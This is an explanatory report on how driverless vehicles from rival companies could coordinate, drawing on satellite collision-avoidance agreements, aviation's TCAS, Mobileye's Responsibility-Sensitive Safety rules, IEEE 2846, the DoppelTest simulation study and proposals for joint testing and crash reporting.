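On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) raised the orbit of its Aeolus satellite by about 350 metres to avoid one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. SpaceX had decided not to move its satellite when the estimated probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000. The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000, ten times ESA's threshold, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later messages. Only one satellite moved, which was the right result, but this was partly because of a communication failure.

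In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that when their spacecraft might collide, Starlink satellites would move and NASA's would stay on course. This keeps the spacecraft from accidentally moving into each other's path, without a negotiation each time. SpaceX has to do the manoeuvring, but its satellites can avoid collisions automatically. They made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, far too many to arrange by email.

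Such agreements cover only the operators that sign them. In autumn 2025, a NASA official said that China's space agency had warned NASA of a possible collision for the first time, and had proposed moving the Chinese satellite while NASA held still. But in December, a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite. A SpaceX executive said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it had checked for conflicts before launch and that the encounter came almost 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket.

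In January 2026, SpaceX announced Stargaze, a tracking service that uses sensors on Starlink satellites and offers other operators free collision warnings. Better tracking helps operators notice a possible collision, but they still have to agree on which satellite should move.

### What carries over to roads

The most useful lesson from TCAS is to standardise a small message and the response to it. Two cars meeting at a narrow gap would need little more than a "do not enter" message and a tie-break rule, even if they ran different driving software. ACAS X shows that developers can later improve the software without changing the message.

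Aviation also standardises the decision logic itself. All four manufacturers of TCAS equipment use the same collision avoidance and coordination algorithms. A TCAS unit therefore nearly always encounters units running the same logic or an earlier version of it, which avoids most of the cross-play problem. Carmakers are unlikely to accept shared software for all their driving, but they could accept it for a few situations where cars get stuck.

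Robotaxis could also adopt aviation's approach to certification and monitoring. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters during the development of ACAS Xa, and pilots later used the system for nine months on ordinary flights across the United States. Aircraft broadcast a report whenever TCAS issues an order, which lets regulators and researchers look for recurring faults. A similar reporting system for robotaxis would cover every standoff and long stoppage, including those without a collision.

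Governments made TCAS compulsory only after fatal collisions. The United States passed its requirement after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people, and the worldwide requirement followed a 1996 collision in India that killed 349. The mandates depended on transponders, which airliners already carried for air traffic control. Most cars have no equivalent, and it would be unreasonable to require pedestrians to carry one.

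Crowding is a greater obstacle. TCAS was designed to handle up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, or about one per 11 square kilometres. Traffic in the Tartu driving simulation was about 9,000 times as dense. Most conflicts in the air involve only two aircraft, whereas a car that swerves away from one vehicle may hit a cyclist. Even ACAS X may find no good manoeuvre when an aircraft is equally close on each side.

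Cars also have much less time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 70 metres in the five seconds that TCAS allows a pilot to react. An automated driving system can react faster than a pilot, but it may have only a second or two after someone steps out from behind a van. TCAS stops issuing avoidance instructions below about 1,000 feet, where there is less room to manoeuvre. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided below that height near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people, although TCAS had worked as designed.

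Unlike an airliner in flight, a car can stop. Two cars that fail to agree can usually avoid a serious crash by braking, so a road protocol does not have to resolve every conflict within seconds, although the stopped cars may block the street.

Training helps aviation too, but it did not prevent the Überlingen collision. All the pilots on the Tupolev had received TCAS training, yet they followed the controller's instructions instead of the system's. Automated cars could follow a coordination order more consistently, as long as their developers had decided in advance how to rank it against instructions from police and remote assistants. Human drivers would be less predictable, since most would have had no training and might never have received such an order.

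Planning trips in advance, as the drone companies do, suits places where vehicles can keep to a timetable, such as depots and loading bays. On a public street, a robotaxi cannot reserve a block of road for 10:03 if it may spend two minutes behind a delivery van. A standing agreement like the one between NASA and SpaceX is easier to adapt. Two fleet operators could agree whose car reverses when two of their cars meet nose to nose. The cars would not need radios, but they would have to recognise each other. The operators could alternate who reverses by day or by street, so that the same company's passengers would not always have to wait.

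## Shared safety rules and joint testing

Two fleet operators can agree whose car reverses, but each new company would need an agreement with all the others. A common safety rule avoids the need for these separate agreements if every car can follow it using only its own sensors. Companies have to test their cars with each other's software to find out whether cars that follow the rule also work well together.

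### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on every side, cannot stop them from steering into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It rests on five principles:

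1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way. A car with a green light still has to brake for one stuck in the junction, if it has room to stop.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

RSS turns these principles into minimum distances and required responses. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, for example, are too close lengthwise but not sideways. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car comes too close behind another in the same lane, it must brake. If two cars in neighbouring lanes come too close sideways, they must stop moving towards each other.

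### The safe following distance

The safe gap *d* behind another car is:

*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, and *r* is the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the car ahead brakes at *B*, the hardest braking the rule allows for. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

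Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The car behind covers 10.25 metres before it responds and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

The result depends heavily on *B*, which the car behind cannot measure. The last column of the table shows how many cars could use a lane per hour if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe gap.

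| Hardest braking expected from the car ahead | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65 m | 1,020 |

If a car keeps a gap of 32 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the worst case is a collision at about 29 km/h. The car behind could still avoid the collision by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

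Two companies can also apply the same formula and disagree about who is at fault. Suppose company X uses 8 for *B* and company Y uses 6. One of Y's cars moves into a lane 36 metres ahead of one of X's, with both travelling at 20 metres per second. The gap is safe under Y's value, and the lane change is proper. But under X's value the cars were already too close lengthwise, so Y's car should have stopped moving sideways and would be to blame for a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

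### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no two cars on a multi-lane road will collide if all cars always respond as RSS requires and stay within the assumed limits on braking and acceleration. The proof considers two cars that start at a safe distance. Before they can collide, the distance must become unsafe. When it does, there is still just enough room for the required response to prevent a collision. The response continues until the distance is safe again or the cars have stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. At junctions, the rules also account for which route has priority.

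A car in dense traffic can work out an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one. This works because the basic rules never require a car to speed up. If they also required a car to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The guarantee does not cover deadlock. Suppose two cars approach each other head-on at 5 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and both can brake at 4 metres per second squared. They must begin to respond when they are 14.5 metres apart, and both come to a stop. Each may then stand still or back away, but RSS does not require either to back away, so the two cars can block each other at a narrow gap indefinitely without breaking the rule.

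RSS also does not guarantee good traffic flow, as the last column of the table shows. The formula assumes that distances and speeds are measured correctly, so a car that misjudges them can be in danger without responding. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors in a separate statistical model.

### Criticisms and replies

Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's response to the San Francisco blackout, examined the physics of RSS in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019). One of his two co-authors was from Intel, which also funded the work. The paper points out that the braking ability of the car ahead is unknown, and a car's own braking ability may be unknown too. Worn tyres, wet brakes, a slope or a bend can all reduce it. One car may even be on cleared road while the other is on ice. For two cars travelling at 90 km/h, the safe gaps in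 the paper's table range from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each car can brake. A car that always kept the largest gap would be useless in ordinary traffic.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case the formula misses and added a correction for it. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the car behind has much better brakes, it can hit the car ahead while both are still slowing down, even though its calculated stopping point is farther back. For example, if the car ahead brakes at 4 and the car behind at 8, with the other numbers as before, the original formula gives a safe gap of zero. The car behind actually needs 1.9 metres, because it gets closer before it responds and briefly afterwards.

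One proposal for handling unknown conditions is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or possible ice on a hill. Engineers can prove a safe gap for each category, and the car estimates which one applies. This keeps gaps short in good weather, but the proof helps only if the car has picked the right category.

Another objection is that a car prepared for the worst will drive too timidly and hold up traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's follow-up paper, replies that RSS relies on reasonable assumptions, not the worst that is physically possible, so cars can drive with agility. This is fair as long as the assumptions hold, but the shorter gaps they allow leave less room when they don't.

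*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye did not write its rules in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences systematically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this objection. It expresses the rule for following another car in a form that a computer can check, and proves with a theorem prover that the rule prevents collisions between cars in line. It also carries the proof over to the program that runs in simulation, which reduces the risk of an error in translating the mathematics into code.

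Gaps in the driving scenarios that safety rules cover are harder to fix. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that engineers have to write and prove a separate rule for each kind of scenario, and the number of scenarios is huge. Hasuo still considers the effort worthwhile because a proved rule stays valid and developers can use it for decades.

### IEEE 2846: common assumptions without common numbers

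The engineering association IEEE released the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. It lists assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. For a car following another, the assumption is a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions are limits on walking speed, response time and how quickly the person changes direction.

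The standard does not set values for its limits. An overview from January 2022 gives them only as symbols, such as a maximum braking rate β_max (IEEE, 2022). Choosing values can be difficult. In studies the overview cites, the highest pedestrian speeds range from 1.8 metres per second for walking to 12.4 for running, and a car that always allowed for someone sprinting from the kerb would hardly move. At the time, the working group knew of only two regulations that gave values for such limits. A German rule lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency.

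According to IEEE, a 2025 amendment to the standard adds lane changes and more types of road users, and a separate guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose and check the values. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Companies X and Y could therefore both meet the standard and still disagree about the 36-metre gap. The simplest remedy is for a regulator to set the value of *B* for each type of road and weather. If that is too rigid, companies could publish their values, and a car changing lanes could leave the 40 metres that the more cautious company expects. Publishing the values would also show whether one company was assuming gentler braking than its rivals so that its cars could drive closer.

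### Contracts between systems

Hasuo describes the RSS principles as contracts. Each road user must respect certain limits and, in return, may assume that the others do too. Engineers can write similar contracts for other systems that share the road, listing the conditions each system relies on and how it must behave when they hold.

| System | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | At most 100 requests a minute | An answer within one minute |
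| Driverless car | An answer within one minute | It blocks a lane for no more than two minutes |
| Emergency dispatch | No car blocks a lane for more than two minutes | An ambulance arrives within ten minutes |

If a power cut raises the number of requests to 300 a minute, the first assumption fails and remote assistance no longer has to answer within a minute. The cars wait longer than they were designed to, lanes stay blocked and the ambulance arrives late. No system has broken its contract, so an engineer who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong.

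A second promise can stop the failure from spreading. For example, a car that gets no answer within a minute might have to leave the lane without help if it can still drive safely. Someone also has to check that the assumptions still hold while the systems are running. If the help desk raised an alarm at 80 requests a minute, the operator could start withdrawing empty cars before answers slowed down.

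Contracts can also fail when each depends on the other. If two cars' contracts each require the car to give way only if the other does, both cars can drive on without breaching them. RSS avoids this by requiring a car to respond to danger whether or not the other car complies. The conclusion that there will be no collision still depends on every car complying.

A car's driving software may be too complex for anyone to prove that it satisfies its contract. Hasuo suggests adding a simpler program that monitors the safe distance and a backup controller that takes over when the distance is about to become unsafe. Engineers then need to verify only those two parts. This design could suit rival companies, since an inspector could check the monitor and backup without seeing how the main software works.

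### DoppelTest: several copies on one street

A rule or contract covers only the problems its designers thought of, so developers also search for others in simulation. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes DoppelTest, a tool that puts several copies of one driving system on the same simulated street. The researchers used it to test version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

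1. The tool generates scenarios lasting 30 seconds, with routes and starting times for at least two cars, a schedule for the traffic lights, and sometimes pedestrians.
2. Each car runs its own copy of Apollo. The tool gives every copy the exact position, direction and speed of the other cars, in place of camera and lidar data.
3. The tool scores each scenario by how close road users came to each other, how many of their paths crossed, how many different decisions the cars made and how many violations occurred.
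4. It combines and alters the most promising scenarios, much as a breeder selects animals, and runs the new ones.

In 240 hours, DoppelTest produced 165 scenarios with violations. The researchers discarded 42 in which a simulated pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. They sorted the other 123 into eight types.

| Type of fault | Violations |
|---|---|
| Fails to react when another road user changes direction | 41 |
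| Rolls past a stop sign without a full stop | 33 |
| Fails to recognise a slow-moving obstacle | 19 |
| Predicts another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Uses the oncoming lane unsafely to pass | 9 |
| Sets off again at a red light after stopping on the line | 5 |
| Tries to pass a vehicle at a junction instead of giving way | 2 |
| Finds no route although one exists | 2 |

For comparison, the researchers spent the same time testing one copy of Apollo among simulated vehicles that drove at constant speed and ignored everyone else. Apollo was not at fault in any of the 1,109 resulting collisions, and in 1,097 of them the other vehicle hit it from behind. Testing among cars that react sensibly is therefore much better at exposing faults than testing among cars that drive blindly.

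One of the collisions involved three copies. A yellow car moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped green car, then stopped on the centre line to give way to a red car coming the other way. The red car treated the yellow car as a fixed obstacle and tried to go round it, but the green car was in the way, so the red car also stopped on the centre line. Once the red car had stopped, the yellow car continued back to its own lane and hit the green car, which was by then moving at 10 metres per second. Each of the first few decisions looked reasonable, so a test with one copy and a scripted partner might never have produced this sequence.

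Huai and colleagues argue that when every vehicle runs the same software, any violation among them must be a fault in that software. Using identical software makes it easier to assign responsibility, but because the copies share the same conventions, testing them together will not reveal clashes with another company's cars. DoppelTest checks only for collisions, traffic light and stop sign violations, and missing routes, so two copies that waited for each other for the full 30 seconds would pass. The researchers used one map, and because they bypassed the sensors, their results do not cover perception errors.

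### Tests that pair different systems

Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved some way towards mixed testing. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 500 merging scenarios for each of three kinds of traffic: copies of the trained car, cars that follow a standard car-following formula, and cars that hold a constant speed. The trained car merged every time without a collision in the first two kinds. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tests policies among recorded human drivers who do not react, and alongside policies from different training runs. The improvements from its method persisted in both tests. Those policies still came from one training method, so they were probably more alike than software from two companies would be.

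Comparisons of separately built systems usually test them one at a time. *Text2Scenario* (2025) tested four systems in simulated scenarios, where total violations ranged from 48 for Autoware to 128 for Dora-RS. The figures don't measure how Autoware and Dora-RS would interact if they met at a junction. Testing systems together is difficult partly for technical reasons. According to *Drivora* (2026), test methods use different simulators and scenario formats, which makes them hard to reuse and to extend to several automated vehicles. *Drivora* offers a shared platform that separates the driving system from the test method. As of late 2026, no published test is known to have put the current software of two competing robotaxi companies on the same simulated street.

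### A table of every system against every other

A full set of joint tests would produce a table with a row and a column for each company's system, like the table of corridor strategies that Qi and colleagues published. Each cell would show how often two systems got past each other safely and without long delays. The diagonal would show how each system did against copies of itself, and a low score there would indicate a fault the company could find by itself. A system that did badly across its row would probably be hard for anyone to drive alongside. A low score between two systems that did well elsewhere would suggest incompatible conventions, which neither company could discover alone.

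Six companies form 15 pairs. If each company updates its software once a month and repeats its tests with the other five, that makes 360 pairings a year. DoppelTest took about 47 seconds per scenario, so running 1,000 scenarios per pairing would take 13 hours, and the year's tests would take about 4,750 hours. Ten computers could finish that in 20 days, so the number of pairs is not a serious obstacle to basic testing. Commercial systems would need more computing power, particularly with simulated sensors.

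Rare failures take much more testing to rule out. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need around three million scenarios without a failure, or four and a half years of computing for one pair. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to statistical testing in general, since even a small software change could mean starting again. Huai et al. (2026) note that an unchanged driving system may also behave differently when a test is repeated. Testers therefore have to run each scenario several times and concentrate on situations where clashes are most likely, such as narrow gaps, merges and dark signals.

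Trade secrets are the main obstacle to joint testing. A company will not give its driving software to a competitor, but a neutral laboratory could run each system as a sealed program. DoppelTest passes only positions, directions and speeds between its copies of the driving software. If the laboratory did the same, no company would have to reveal how its software makes decisions. A company could still learn from repeated tests how readily a rival's cars give way, and use this to make its own cars drive more aggressively. The laboratory could reduce this risk by choosing the scenarios itself and sending details of a failure only to the two companies concerned.

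Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that is accurate for one driving system may not be accurate for another, because people may react to the new system in ways the simulator does not include. Joint testing avoids this problem for the other automated cars, which run their real software, but not for human drivers and pedestrians. Tests with real cars on a closed track would also include perception errors.

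### What crash reports reveal

American companies have to report many crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. These can include a good deal of detail about a collision between driverless machines. For example, one report, almost certainly about the Waymo's collision with the delivery robot, gives the order in which the two moved, but readers need press coverage to identify the robot's operator.

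Crash reports are much weaker evidence of how often such collisions happen. Calculating a collision rate requires the number of encounters between driverless vehicles, which companies do not publish. Like conflicts between drones, these encounters can increase much faster than fleet size, so the lack of reported collisions between rival robotaxis in 2026 is little help in predicting how many will happen when the fleets are larger.

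Standoffs without contact would not normally appear in crash reports. The three-way standoff in Austin became public because pedestrians filmed it. Crash reports would be far more useful if they stated whether the other vehicle was driverless, who operated it and which software versions were running, and if they included a shared case number when two companies report the same event. Regulators could also collect reports of long standoffs between fleets. More reporting takes companies time, and a long list of trivial events can hide the important ones, so it would make sense to include only standoffs longer than, say, two minutes.

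### Stoppage data and joint emergency exercises

Waymo disclosed the total number of long stoppages during the San Francisco blackout but claimed confidentiality for the details. SFMTA wants regulators to reject such claims for stoppages on public roads. It expects more companies to start driverless services and warns that confidentiality disputes could otherwise last for years, as they have with ride-hailing companies.

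There is a strong case for disclosure because the city can use the data to prevent the next failure. With records of individual stoppages, rather than just a total number, planners could check whether cars repeatedly stop near a fire station, or whether a company's depot sends returning cars past an emergency facility. Waymo commented that experts must review stoppages manually to evaluate them. Raw figures do need careful interpretation, since a two-minute stop on a quiet street may be harmless. SFMTA says city staff and the companies should review the data together. Companies may also worry that locations would reveal where their customers travel. The state could address that concern by giving cities the full records and publishing only rounded locations after a delay.

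Detailed records would also make emergency exercises more realistic. SFMTA notes that planners often use reviews of real events to build tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. An exercise based on the blackout could start with dark traffic signals, then add a fire, an overloaded hotline and a failure of the mobile phone network. Dispatchers and company staff would have to say whom they would contact, how long it would take and what they would do if nobody answered.

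All the fleets in a city should take part in the same exercise, because two companies might each have a sensible plan to withdraw their cars but send them down the same street or towards the same charging site. On-road exercises can then test assumptions made in tabletop exercises, such as that a firefighter can get a stopped car to move. On-road exercises are expensive and disrupt traffic, so a city could hold them at night with a few dozen cars, and repeat them when a company greatly expands its fleet or a new company arrives.
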